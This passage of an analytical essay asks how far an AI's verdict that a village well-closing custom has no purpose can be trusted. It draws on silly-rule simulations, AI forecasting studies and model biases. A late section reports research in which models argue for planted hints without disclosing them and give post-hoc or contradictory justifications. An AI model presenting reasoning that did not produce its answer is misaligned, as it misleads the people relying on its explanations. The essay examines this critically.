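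These findings do not show that a quarter, or two-fifths, of village customs are useless. Researchers tend to test treatments that somebody already doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results. Both would make reversals more common in published studies than among medical practices generally. The reviewers also counted practices as established even if they were not in widespread use. And a reversal means that a practice did no better than some alternative on the outcomes the trial measured, so a treatment that did not improve survival could still relieve pain that nobody recorded.

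Customs also differ from treatments in ways that could push the figure up or down. Most treatments were introduced recently and for a stated purpose, so a trial can check whether they achieve it. A custom that has lasted two centuries has had longer to fail noticeably, which may make it more likely to be useful. But a custom with no stated purpose may be more likely to be an accident, since nobody ever had to claim that it worked. A custom can also be harder to test than a pill, because the village can't close its one well to half the households and compare what happens to the water.

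### The removals nobody studied

The medical reviews have one great advantage over the stories about customs, which is that they can be used to calculate rates. Prasad and colleagues knew how many tests of established practice they had read, including those that upheld it, but nobody knows how many customs Indonesian officials ended in the 1970s without any trouble.

Customs whose loss did harm attract researchers and journalists, who have little to write about when a useless custom disappears. Lansing was in Bali to study the history of its temples when the crops failed. Had the harvests stayed high, there would have been no dispute to explain, and few people outside Bali would have heard of the rice calendar. Victorian households in Britain followed elaborate rules about leaving calling cards. Those rules disappeared, and if anyone has looked for resulting damage, the findings have not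 become a standard example in arguments about tradition.

Published case studies can badly mislead readers about how often abolishing customs does harm. Suppose that two regions each abolish 1,000 customs, of which 20 had a function in the first region and 400 in the second. Scholars in each region publish ten case studies, eight about a custom whose loss did harm and two about a custom that nobody missed. A reader who relies only on the case studies will conclude that abolition went wrong 80 percent of the time in both regions, though the true share is 2 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second. He can learn from the case studies that abolition sometimes goes wrong, and how, but not how often.

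Some failures also go unreported because the harm is too slow or too scattered for anyone to trace it to the loss of the custom that prevented it, as in Henrich's manioc example. The abolition then looks like a success, and people soon forget it. If Ashraf and colleagues are right, a campaign that ended bride price could keep some girls out of school without anyone making the connection, because their families would have many other reasons to give. So neither the shortage of reported failures nor the fame of some of them shows how common failures are.

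### Is there a base rate?

No one seems to have measured the base rate, meaning the share of unexplained customs that have a function. To measure it, researchers would have to choose the customs before they knew what happened when villages dropped them. They might take every custom that officials or travellers recorded in one district around 1900 and find out which ones each village later dropped. They could then compare villages that dropped a custom with villages that kept it, and count how often the two groups differed in water, health, income or quarrels. This would still miss any function that the researchers had not thought to measure.

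Even allowing for the doubts about each case, Bali and the Indian dowry laws make it hard to believe that customs that seem useless or harmful never benefit the people who keep them. The medical trials make it equally hard to believe that established practices nearly always work. But the trials don't show how often customs of unknown function turn out to be useful, because doctors could say what each treatment was for.

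The Bali and dowry cases may also be a poor guide to customs that their keepers can't explain. Balinese farmers knew what their calendar did, and economists had published reasons to think that dowry protects wives. Customs that nobody can explain might have a function less often, because people tend to notice large benefits. But they might also have benefits that are too slow or rare for people to notice. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

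The evidence is therefore compatible with anywhere from a few percent to more than half of unexplained customs having a function. If opening the well would be sensible at one end of that range and foolish at the other, the office can't decide based on how such reforms usually go. It would have to learn something about this well, or about how often the AI is wrong when it finds no purpose.

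## How rules with no direct use can support a group

Suppose the district office measures the water for several years and finds that the closed month makes no difference to the well, the animals or anyone's health. The AI would be right about everything measurable at the well, but the rule might still be useful, because the villagers see each other keep it and learn from this how far they can rely on one another in other matters. Computer scientists and a legal scholar have developed this idea in some detail, though almost entirely in simulations.

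### Important rules and silly rules

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call a rule important if other people benefit directly when someone obeys it. Speed limits are important in this sense because a driver who keeps to them makes an accident less likely for everyone else on the road. A silly rule gives nobody else a direct material benefit. If a woman goes out without the head covering her neighbours expect, they may be offended and may punish her, but she has done them no material harm. The researchers chose the word "silly" to startle readers, but stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who keep them.

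The main example of such rules comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. Someone who only wanted arrows that fly would drop much of this work. One man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, and the others mock him, which is the best evidence that these practices are rules and not just habits. He is also the only man who does not mix with the rest of the village.

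The paper first describes silly rules as having no "discernible" direct effect on welfare, but its model uses rules that have no direct effect at all. The closed month fits the first description, and nobody knows whether it fits the second. Important rules can also come to look silly. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people passed a lesson down a chain of learners. The first generation learned that an action was unwise, such as eating poisonous berries, but heard nothing about whether it was forbidden. Teachers increasingly left out the reason and just told learners not to eat the berries, which learners tended to take as a prohibition. By the fourth generation, learners reliably concluded that the action was forbidden and that people would punish it. A village could lose the reason for a closed well in the same way.

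The argument about silly rules applies even if the rule has no forgotten reason behind it and the AI is right that it has no direct effect.

### What people learn by watching

People in a group depend on bystanders for help. If a merchant cheats a widow over the price of her grain, it matters a lot whether her neighbours will take her side. She can't know this in advance, and people may cheat so rarely that she has few chances to find out. If she expects too little help, she will give up trading that would have been good for her, and if she expects too much, she will lose her grain.

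Silly rules come up more often, and breaking them does little harm. The widow can watch whether the same neighbours object when somebody breaks one. If they usually do, she has some reason to think they would also object to the merchant. Over time, she gets a more accurate idea of how well the group enforces the rules that matter to her, without having to be cheated first. This assumes that the people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones.

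### The simulated groups

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested the idea on simulated groups of 100 members. Some members are punishers, who always act against a violation, and the rest never do. In each round the members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as the bystander, and the program picks a rule at random for each meeting. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not. Under an important rule, the victim gains one point when the outsider obeys and loses one when he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting to show that they are punishers. Any member can leave before a round and receive nothing from then on.

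Members know the rules and the payoffs but not the share of punishers. Each member's estimate of this share is based on two numbers, α and β, which work like a tally of the punishers and non-punishers met so far. After each meeting, the member adds one to the matching number and expects the next bystander to be a punisher with probability α/(α + β). Ignoring the cost of signalling, belonging is worthwhile only if that probability is above one half.

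The researchers varied the share of meetings that fall under silly rules, which they call the density, d. Raising the density adds silly meetings without reducing the number of important ones. At a density of 0.9, a member has ten meetings in the time that a member of a group with no silly rules has one, and on average only one of the ten is important. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers also adjusted how heavily members discount the future, replacing the discount factor γ with 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ). This makes the important meetings worth the same in total at every density, so silly rules add only information and the cost of signalling.

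If signalling uses no resources, more silly rules are always better. The paper proves that as the density of silly rules approaches one, members' loss from starting out ignorant shrinks to zero, because they can watch a huge number of silly meetings before the next important one.

When signalling takes points from members, the results depend on how sure members are of one another. The first simulations used settled groups in which 60 percent of members were punishers. Members began with a tally of 30 to 20, so their estimate of that share was both correct and confident. Silly rules only did harm here. When each signal took 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. By a rough calculation, an important meeting is worth 0.2 points on average to the victim (0.6 − 0.4), and a member is the victim half the time, so it is worth 0.1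 points to each member. A punisher who signals in ten meetings to get one important one loses 0.2 points.

The next experiment kept the share of punishers at 60 percent but made members less certain of it. They began with a tally of 1.2 punishers to 0.8 non-punishers, which gives the same estimate of 0.6 but represents very little experience. One meeting with a non-punisher now lowers the estimate to 0.4 (1.2 ÷ 3), whereas with the old tally it would fall only to 0.59 (30 ÷ 51). A member who has one bad meeting early on may therefore leave a good group. Silly rules largely prevented this when signalling was only a small burden. About three-quarters of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised.

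In the last simulations, only 40 percent of members were punishers, so everyone would have done better to leave. At a signalling cost of 0.0005, groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed within a few time steps, while groups with fewer took much longer. The paper counts the quick collapse as a success because members found out sooner that the group was no longer worth staying in. So silly rules help members judge a group correctly, and don't always hold it together. That may be less reassuring in a village, where few people can leave as easily as the simulated members can.

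### Practice at enforcing rules

Those members know from the start how to enforce a rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to learn it. Each agent is a neural network that starts by acting at random and learns by trial and error to collect points. Eight agents at a time move around a small two-dimensional world and earn four points for every berry they eat. The berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it starts to earn only one point per berry. By then it has eaten so many others that it can't easily work out which one caused the drop. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

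The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions. The first had no rules. The second had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke it appeared to the others in a different colour, and any of them could gain 15 points by punishing it. The third had the same taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry. Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo did, and their groups eventually earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

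The pointless taboo on the harmless berry helped further, but only for a while. When the researchers divided the training into ten stretches, groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The results for the fourth and fifth held up after correction for the ten comparisons. The extra taboo seems to have helped because it produced more offenders, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Catching and punishing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, whereas obeying means learning which particular berry to avoid. Agents with two taboos therefore learned to punish sooner, and the prompt punishment made it easier to learn what not to eat.

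To check this, the researchers tested agents individually, each in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that punished more early on also spent less time poisoned later, although among populations with two taboos this link could have been due to chance.

The advantage disappeared once the agents had learned the rules, so a silly rule should help children and newcomers more than experienced adults. Köster and colleagues also chose the taboos themselves and programmed the reward for punishing. They point out that higher earnings in a simulation do not show that silly rules evolved in human societies for this reason.

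### What the village could lose

In the well case, the AI infers that the village loses nothing by dropping the rule because the rule has no direct effect. The simulations illustrate one way that dropping a rule with no direct effect could still harm the village.

Suppose the village also has an important rule that in a drought, each household may take only two buckets a day from the other water source, forty minutes away. Droughts come about once in ten years. A woman who married into the village five years ago has never seen one, and she is deciding whether to keep two cows, which would survive a drought only if her neighbours respected the limit and stood up to anyone who didn't. But she has seen five closed months. She has seen an aunt send a boy home with an empty bucket, and she knows which families let their own children off.

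Suppose she arrived with the shaken belief from the simulation, 1.2 to 0.8, and has since seen ten people break the closure and somebody object six times. She therefore estimates a 0.6 chance (7.2 ÷ 12) that a neighbour will enforce a rule. In her first drought, she sees a man take five buckets while nobody objects. Her estimate falls to 0.55 (7.2 ÷ 13), so she still expects the limit to be enforced more often than not. Without the closed months, the same incident would have lowered her estimate to 0.4 (1.2 ÷ 3). She might then have started taking extra buckets before the water ran out, and her neighbours would have seen her do it.

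If the village had dropped the closure, nobody would have noticed any loss until that drought, and even then probably nobody would have blamed the open well. More measurements of the water wouldn't have shown what the closure was for, and comparing the village with its neighbours might not either. If nearby villages draw water all year and have no trouble in droughts, the closure probably does nothing for the water, but people in those villages may get the same information from a different silly rule. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* points out that important rules tend to vary only for a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none, so neighbouring villages are likely to have different ones.

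Köster and colleagues also mention an older proposal that arbitrary rules survive as low-effort signals of group membership, which make it easier for members to cooperate. An AI could therefore defend a narrower statement than its verdict, such as "I can find no direct effect, and I don't know what the villagers learn about each other by keeping the rule."

### Telling a rule from a habit

To say more than that, an AI would have to know whether the villagers enforce the closure or merely keep it, since an unenforced habit doesn't give people this kind of information. Language models seem to be poor at telling the two apart by observation. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group of other models that were discussing hard exam questions and had a rule the newcomer didn't know. The researchers made up 48 of these rules, such as ending every message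 with an invented word or including a particular symbol. If the newcomer followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. If it broke the rule, they replied "No response."

Newcomers with only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on one of the strongest models. They did better when the researchers added a component that rewrote their messages to fit the group's rules, but the results varied widely between rules. Newcomers followed rules that needed one small insertion about 61 percent of the time, and rules that required using a word an exact number of times about 17 percent of the time.

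The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. Newcomers copied these along with the rule. In one case, the component's description of the "norm" included the real rule and three of these habits, without distinguishing between them. Newcomers kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When messages were limited to 200 words and established members had a habit of opening with a sonnet, newcomers did the same and ran out of room for the answer and the rule. The strongest model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, they do so less when they lose something by it.

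These models made the opposite mistake to the AI at the well, because they treated too much as a rule. They also had to learn by watching, while the office describes its rule in words. The study therefore suggests that a model given recordings or minutes of village life might not work out which practices the villagers enforce, but it doesn't show that a model will dismiss silly rules too easily. The villagers could identify the enforced practices much more easily, since each of them knows who would scold them. Another test of the same ability, *NormGym* (2026), puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm. According to its description, seeing people comply only narrows down what the rule might be, while seeing them punish someone is direct evidence of what they forbid.

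### Weak points in the argument

The same distinction can count against the closed month. If nobody has broken the rule in living memory and nobody talks about it, keeping it gives villagers little evidence of how their neighbours would treat an offender. In the simulation, punishers signal at every meeting, even when nobody misbehaves. A village would need an equivalent, such as grandparents who mention the rule every October. And if half the households draw water at night and everyone knows it, people learn from the closure that their neighbours don't enforce rules.

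The village also looks more like the settled groups, in which silly rules were only a burden, than like the shaken ones. Its families have known each other for generations, so the grandparents probably have nothing to learn from the closed month, although the woman who has just married in has a lot to learn from it.

A bigger problem is the forty hours spent carrying water. The first simulation counts only the cost of showing that one is willing to punish. Outsiders obey or break the rules, so nobody in the group bears the burden of obeying. In the village, the people who watch also carry the water. Even without that burden, groups with many silly rules collapsed when showing this willingness cost a fiftieth of what was at stake in one important meeting. The second simulation counts some of the burden, because agents have to pass up a harmless berry, and the gain from silly rules there was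 temporary. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the same work, calls these costs a strong counterweight to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors likewise advise that where keeping every rule would be very burdensome, an AI should protect the important ones and compromise on the silly ones.

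Neither simulation depends on which silly rule a group has. The widow would learn as much from a rule against whistling on the path as from one against drawing water. At most, then, the argument shows that a village should have some visible, enforced rules that are easy to keep, and the closed month is not easy to keep. The 2021 draft says that silly rules "can be created as needed", but that is probably too optimistic. Its agents punish offenders because the experimenters reward them for it. Villagers are unlikely to scold anyone for breaking a rule that the district office has just invented, whereas they already care about an old one.

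Most villages have many old rules of this kind, about greetings, dress, seating and food. Suppose this one has ten important rules and forty silly ones, all of which come up equally often. Dropping the closure reduces the density of silly rules only from 0.80 to 0.796 (39 ÷ 49), but dropping all forty reduces it to zero. An adviser who judged the rules one at a time could correctly say each time that the village would hardly notice the change, and so persuade it to drop all forty.

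People can also use the argument to excuse almost any custom. Families enforced foot-binding strictly and everyone could see the result, so it must have taught people a lot about their neighbours. If that counts as a function, every enforced custom has one, and defenders of a custom no longer need to look for evidence. Elster made much the same complaint about Marxists who found a benefit to capitalism in every institution. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a particular custom should therefore have to show that people in the group are unsure of one another, that some important rule relies on the same enforcers, and that no less burdensome rule would do the same job. The last condition looks very hard to show for the well.

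### Evidence from real groups

Experiments with people could supply some of the missing evidence. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* sets out a method for testing whether people who watch others punish certain violations infer general principles of enforcement and apply them to new violations. The argument depends on this, since the woman with the cows has to reason from enforcement at the well to enforcement of the drought limit. Even a clear result would not show whether she learns enough this way to change what she does.

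Field studies would have to compare groups that dropped a harmless rule with similar groups that kept theirs. Before the change, researchers would choose a few unrelated important rules, such as repaying loans, turning up to repair the road, or waiting one's turn at the spring. They would record how often people broke these rules and how often anyone objected. They would also ask villagers to predict what their neighbours would do about an offence, and compare the predictions with what happened. If the simulations are a good guide, predictions should become less accurate after the rule is dropped, especially among newcomers and the young, and then enforcement or trust should decline. The effect should be smaller in villages with many other silly rules. Researchers would need to compare whole villages, because letting a few households ignore a rule that depends on everyone keeping it changes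 what the others learn from it.

The opposite could also happen. People who no longer spend forty hours carrying water might have more time and goodwill for repairing the road, and enforcement of the important rules might improve. If the villagers' predictions stayed as accurate and the queue at the spring as orderly as before, that would be good evidence that they had not been learning anything they needed from the closed month.

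## How much an AI's finding of no purpose is worth

An AI's failure to find a purpose for the closed month is evidence that there is none only if the AI would probably have found one that existed. The miss rate, which is the share of useful customs that an AI calls pointless, measures this. The office doesn't know the miss rate of the model it consulted, but a calculation with assumed figures shows how much the weight of the AI's finding depends on it.

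### From 30 percent to 16

Suppose there are 1,000 customs that nobody can explain, of which 300 benefit the people who keep them and 700 do nothing. An AI judges all of them and answers "no purpose" for about 630 of the 700 that do nothing (90 percent) and about 120 of the 300 useful ones (a miss rate of 40 percent). The village knows only that its closed month is one of the 750 customs that got this answer. Since 120 of those are useful, the chance that the closed month is useful is 120 ÷ 750, or 16 percent, down from 30 percent before the AI answered.

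With a miss rate of 20 percent, the AI would answer "no purpose" for 690 customs, only 60 of them useful, and the chance that a custom given this answer was useful would fall to 8.7 percent. If the AI missed 90 percent of useful customs, it would answer "no purpose" equally often whether or not a custom did anything, and the chance would stay at 30 percent. The village would then learn nothing from the answer, even if the AI knew a great deal about wells.

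The chance that a custom is useful before the AI examines it matters as much as the AI's miss rate. Judging by what happened after earlier customs were abolished, that chance could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The table shows the chance that a custom is useful after the AI has found no purpose for it, assuming that the AI finds no purpose for about 90 percent of customs that have no use.

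| Chance of being useful before the AI answers | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 40% | Miss rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% | 31% | 47% |

The village also has to decide how low the chance must be before it opens the well, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

This calculation does not use the AI's stated confidence. Suppose the model adds the word "certainly" to half of its 750 answers, more or less at random. Then 315 idle customs and 60 useful ones get the word, and the chance that one of these customs is useful is still 16 percent. The word would be informative if the model attached it to half of the idle customs but only a sixth of the useful ones it had missed, since the chance would then be 6 percent (20 ÷ 335). But the office could learn this only by comparing the model's earlier answers with the truth, which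 it would also have to do to work out the miss rate.

### Why the miss rate may be high

A model may recognise the purpose of most customs and still do badly on the ones people ask it about, which are those nobody can explain. Suppose a region has 100 useful customs, of which people understand 80. If the model recognises the purpose of 75 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20, it misses the purpose of 20 percent of all the customs and 75 percent of the unexplained ones.

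A model with no written account of the closed month would have to work out its function as an engineer would, from facts such as how fast the water seeps back and what lies uphill. The office's letter probably contains only the rule, not these facts. A closed month could be useless in most villages and vital in one where a thin layer of fresh water sits on top of salt water. A model that has read about many villages will tend to give the answer that is right for most of them.

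Slow harms, like the one in Henrich's manioc example, also leave few written records for a model to learn from. And if the closed month mainly shows villagers how far they can rely on one another, the model might find no evidence of that purpose in the water.

On the other hand, groups with similar problems often arrive at similar rules. A model that has read about closed fishing seasons elsewhere may recognise that a custom rests a fishing ground, even if the people who practise it no longer do. These arguments are not measurements, and a true miss rate of 15 percent would be no more surprising than one of 70 percent.

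Asking a second model helps less than people might expect. If the second model had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would answer "no purpose" about 48 useful customs and 567 idle ones, and the chance that the custom is useful would drop from 16 percent to 7.8. But the two models have learned from much the same text, so neither has learned about a function that nobody wrote down. If they always gave the same answers, the chance would stay at 16 percent.

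### A fair test

The famous cases can't show how often a model misses a custom's purpose. Any recent model can explain Bali's temple calendar, because Lansing published his account decades ago and other writers have repeated it since. The office needs to know what the model would have advised in 1971, before anyone had published an explanation.

A fair test would use customs whose function researchers discovered after the model's training data ended. Testers would describe each custom to the model as an official would have before the discovery. They would mix in customs that careful study had found to have no function, then count how often the model answered "no purpose" for each group.

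This test would be hard to run. Discoveries of a custom's function are rare, so collecting thirty cases might take years. Researchers can rarely be sure that a custom has no function, since they may not have measured the thing it affects. News of a discovery also tends to get out early, through talks and drafts. And the test would cover only functions that people have found, which are probably easier for a model to find too. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before a discovery, say before 1970, and ask it about Bali, but a model trained on so much less text would probably be weaker than the one the office used.

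### Forecasting what experiments will show

A finding that a custom does nothing implies a forecast that abolishing it will change nothing. Researchers have tested how well AI models forecast the effects of a change, some taking great care to keep the answers from the models. Economists often publish a plan before an experiment that states whom they will study and what they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, collected such plans for 39 studies whose results first appeared in 2026. AI models that had seen only the plans wrote questions about the size of particular effects. Vivalt matched 3,068 of these questions to published effects and kept 1,459, from 36 papers, after removing poor matches. Six models answered them without web access, each only on papers that came out after its cut-off.

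The newest of them, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. (For the height of adult men, where one standard deviation is about seven centimetres, that would be less than half a centimetre.) Guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Vivalt excluded papers if anyone had disclosed any of their results early, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported some results from the papers she had excluded and none from the 39 she kept. Even when she dropped up to half of the papers, starting with those the models forecast best, the models did better than the simple guess.

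These impressive results make it hard to maintain that a model can't predict what a change will do. But the plans already specified what to measure, such as how a discount affects the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Deciding what to measure is the most difficult question at the well. Nobody has listed the possible effects of the closed month, and "the rule does nothing" is a forecast of zero for everything that could be on that list. Longer plans also tended to produce better forecasts, and the office's letter is a few sentences long. Nearly all the studies tested something new that researchers thought might work, whereas the village would be removing something old that nobody understands.

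Vivalt also scored the policy of always forecasting zero. Its average squared error, which counts large misses heavily, was almost twice Astra's (0.040 against 0.021). A few papers with very surprising results accounted for much of every model's error. A custom that usually has no effect but prevents a disaster in a bad year could be a similar surprise.

The office could make better use of this ability by asking for a forecast instead of a verdict. Vivalt had the models give a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. So a model's stated uncertainty can be informative on the kinds of questions where someone has checked it. The question "How deep will the water be in December if the well stays open, and how sure are you?" is much closer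 to those than "Does this rule have a purpose?"

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested older models on 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals since 2000. For each of 1,261 findings, the model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true finding, its reverse, and no relationship. GPT-4o did best, choosing correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, after its training cut-off, so it was probably not just reproducing papers from its training data, although economists often circulate drafts years before publication.

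Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It averaged 78 percent, but it was right almost every time on 71 percent of the findings and wrong almost every time on 18 percent. It was just as consistent when it was wrong, so asking again would not have exposed the mistakes. Repeating the request in Vivalt's study also produced nearly the same forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.97. If a model is wrong about the well rule, the office could ask it twenty times and get the same wrong answer.

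The "no relationship" option is the closest thing in these studies to an AI's finding that a custom has no purpose. But journals mostly publish findings that something had an effect, so this option was probably wrong nearly every time, and a model could have scored well without ever choosing it. The 78 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often a model is right when it claims that something has no effect.

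Chen and colleagues' analysis only weakly supports the claim in their abstract that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are especially hard to predict. If true, this would matter a good deal here. The topic of a finding had no significant effect on accuracy by itself. For some topics, accuracy depended on whether the finding was positive or negative in tone, but for social norms this dependence was not significant in the two newer models.

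Models seem better at predicting what people will say than what they will do. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, even for studies not public before its training cut-off, though it overestimated the size of the effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment on climate attitudes. The models missed the true effects by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the error of simple regressions fitted to human data, and their errors were largest for what people did.

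Li and Ji found a likely cause in one model, which overestimated how closely people's actions match what they say. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was almost unrelated to action (a correlation of 0.11). In the model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers told the model to reason from a theory of values and beliefs. An AI that reads that nobody in the village can give a reason for the closed month might likewise conclude that nobody's behaviour depends on it. The three models tested were small even when new, and larger ones may do better.

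### Which way models lean

An AI's recommendation to abolish a custom depends on the model's inclinations as well as its knowledge. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test of how models weigh a custom against one person's wishes. In one scenario, someone at a dinner in India wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model chooses whether the person should follow the custom or their preference.

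Mistral almost always favoured the norm, and Qwen and DeepSeek usually did, while Llama and GPT were much more likely to favour personal preference. Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests helpfully, moved Llama strongly and Qwen slightly towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. The advice the office gets may therefore depend partly on which company's product it uses.

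Details in the letter could also affect the answer. The models were more willing to relax a norm in Western and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. They were also more willing to relax norms for reasons of identity or health than for convenience, so a letter about "an old woman with a bad hip" might get a different answer from one about "residents who find the walk tiresome".

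Borah and colleagues also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries. People disagreed most about customs in their own country. The models were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people, and the highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24. An AI could easily report that a village agrees on the rule about its well when half the households are tired of that rule.

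PACT tests whether a person should break a norm, though, not whether a group should abolish it. A model could advise a guest to wait for the host and also advise the family to drop the custom, so the results don't show how readily any model would recommend ending the closed month. Also, most of the models in the main test were small.

Studies of omission bias come closer to the question of abolition. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 moral dilemmas in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering only if you tell him to, and the model is asked whether you should. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether you should stop him. A model that answers "no" both times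 lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so its only consistent preference is for doing nothing.

Eight models did this in 6 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55 percent (Gemma 3 12B) of the dilemmas. Gemini answered "yes" to both questions 23 percent of the time, so it leaned towards action. Within a family of models, larger ones showed less of the bias. Lee and colleagues had picked dilemmas on which rival moral theories disagree. The average rate on these was about 30 percent, compared with 17 percent on a random draw from the full set. They also describe an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, which found a stronger preference for inaction in models than in people but used only 13 pairs of stories.

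If the same lean applies to customs, most models will tend to advise keeping them. Advice to abolish a custom then deserves extra weight only if the lean prevents such advice more often for useful customs than for useless ones, and nothing in these studies shows that. A tool's designers can also reverse the lean, for instance by instructing the tool to recommend repeal unless it finds a reason to keep a rule.

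The office can check for this bias by asking the model about the closure in two separate conversations. In one, the office asks whether the village should end the closure. In the other, the office writes that the closure will end next month unless somebody objects, and asks whether anyone should. If the model answers "no" both times, its advice reflects a preference for not intervening and has little to do with the well.

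The order of the options can matter too. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models from 2024 chose the first answer to opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, when chance would give 37 percent. Warning the models about such biases greatly reduced this one, but made them slightly worse at questions of judgement, such as estimating a figure after reading an irrelevant one. So an office can't count on getting better advice by adding "please be objective" to its letter.

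### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An official who doubts the verdict will probably ask the model to explain it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write out. In one, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose C and argued for it, and they almost never mentioned the hint, even though they would often have answered differently without it. In another, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They traced its internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to a middle step that would lead to that answer.

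This can happen without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), such models lean towards yes or no from the start and then produce contradictory justifications. The office could ask "Does the closed month serve a purpose?" and, separately, "Is the closed month pointless?" If it got a well-argued yes to both, it could disregard both arguments.

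A model sometimes settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that on some tasks researchers can read the final answer from the model's internal state at that point, and can often change the answer by altering that state. When this happens, the conclusion and the written reasoning may both be right, but the official can't learn from the reasoning how the model reached the conclusion.

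Models disclose more in the reasoning they write before an answer than in the answer itself, at least about hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases, and in their answers in about 28.6 percent. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. An official who reads only the answer would still miss most of the admissions, and many products show only a summary of the reasoning or a label such as "analysing".

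### How explanations affect the people who read them

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which showing people an AI's reasoning made them agree with it more. In one phase, participants had a relevant piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI's 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with a short explanation and 81.7 percent with a long one. The rise is only about four points, but it occurred when people had good reason to trust the AI less. Similarly, the shepherd who remembers the well failing one October may be a little less likely to mention that if the AI's verdict comes with three paragraphs about water tables.

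*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why people defer to AI models, though it reports no experiment. Text such as "I first considered X, but on reflection" reads like a person thinking, so people naturally treat the model as someone whose judgement they could adopt. The paper adds that this alone does not make them defer. They defer when they also believe the model knows more than they do, and villagers who can't explain their own rule may well believe that.

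People usually learn whom to trust from results. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who found out the right answers adjusted their trust to how good the advice had been. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Arguing for the truth helped advisers only in a real back-and-forth conversation with people who were already confident of the true answer.

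Nobody in the village is confident about what closing the well for a month does, and if keeping it open did harm, the evidence might take ten years to appear, or never appear. An AI that had given bad advice to every village in the district could therefore be just as convincing in the next one.

### Purposes on demand

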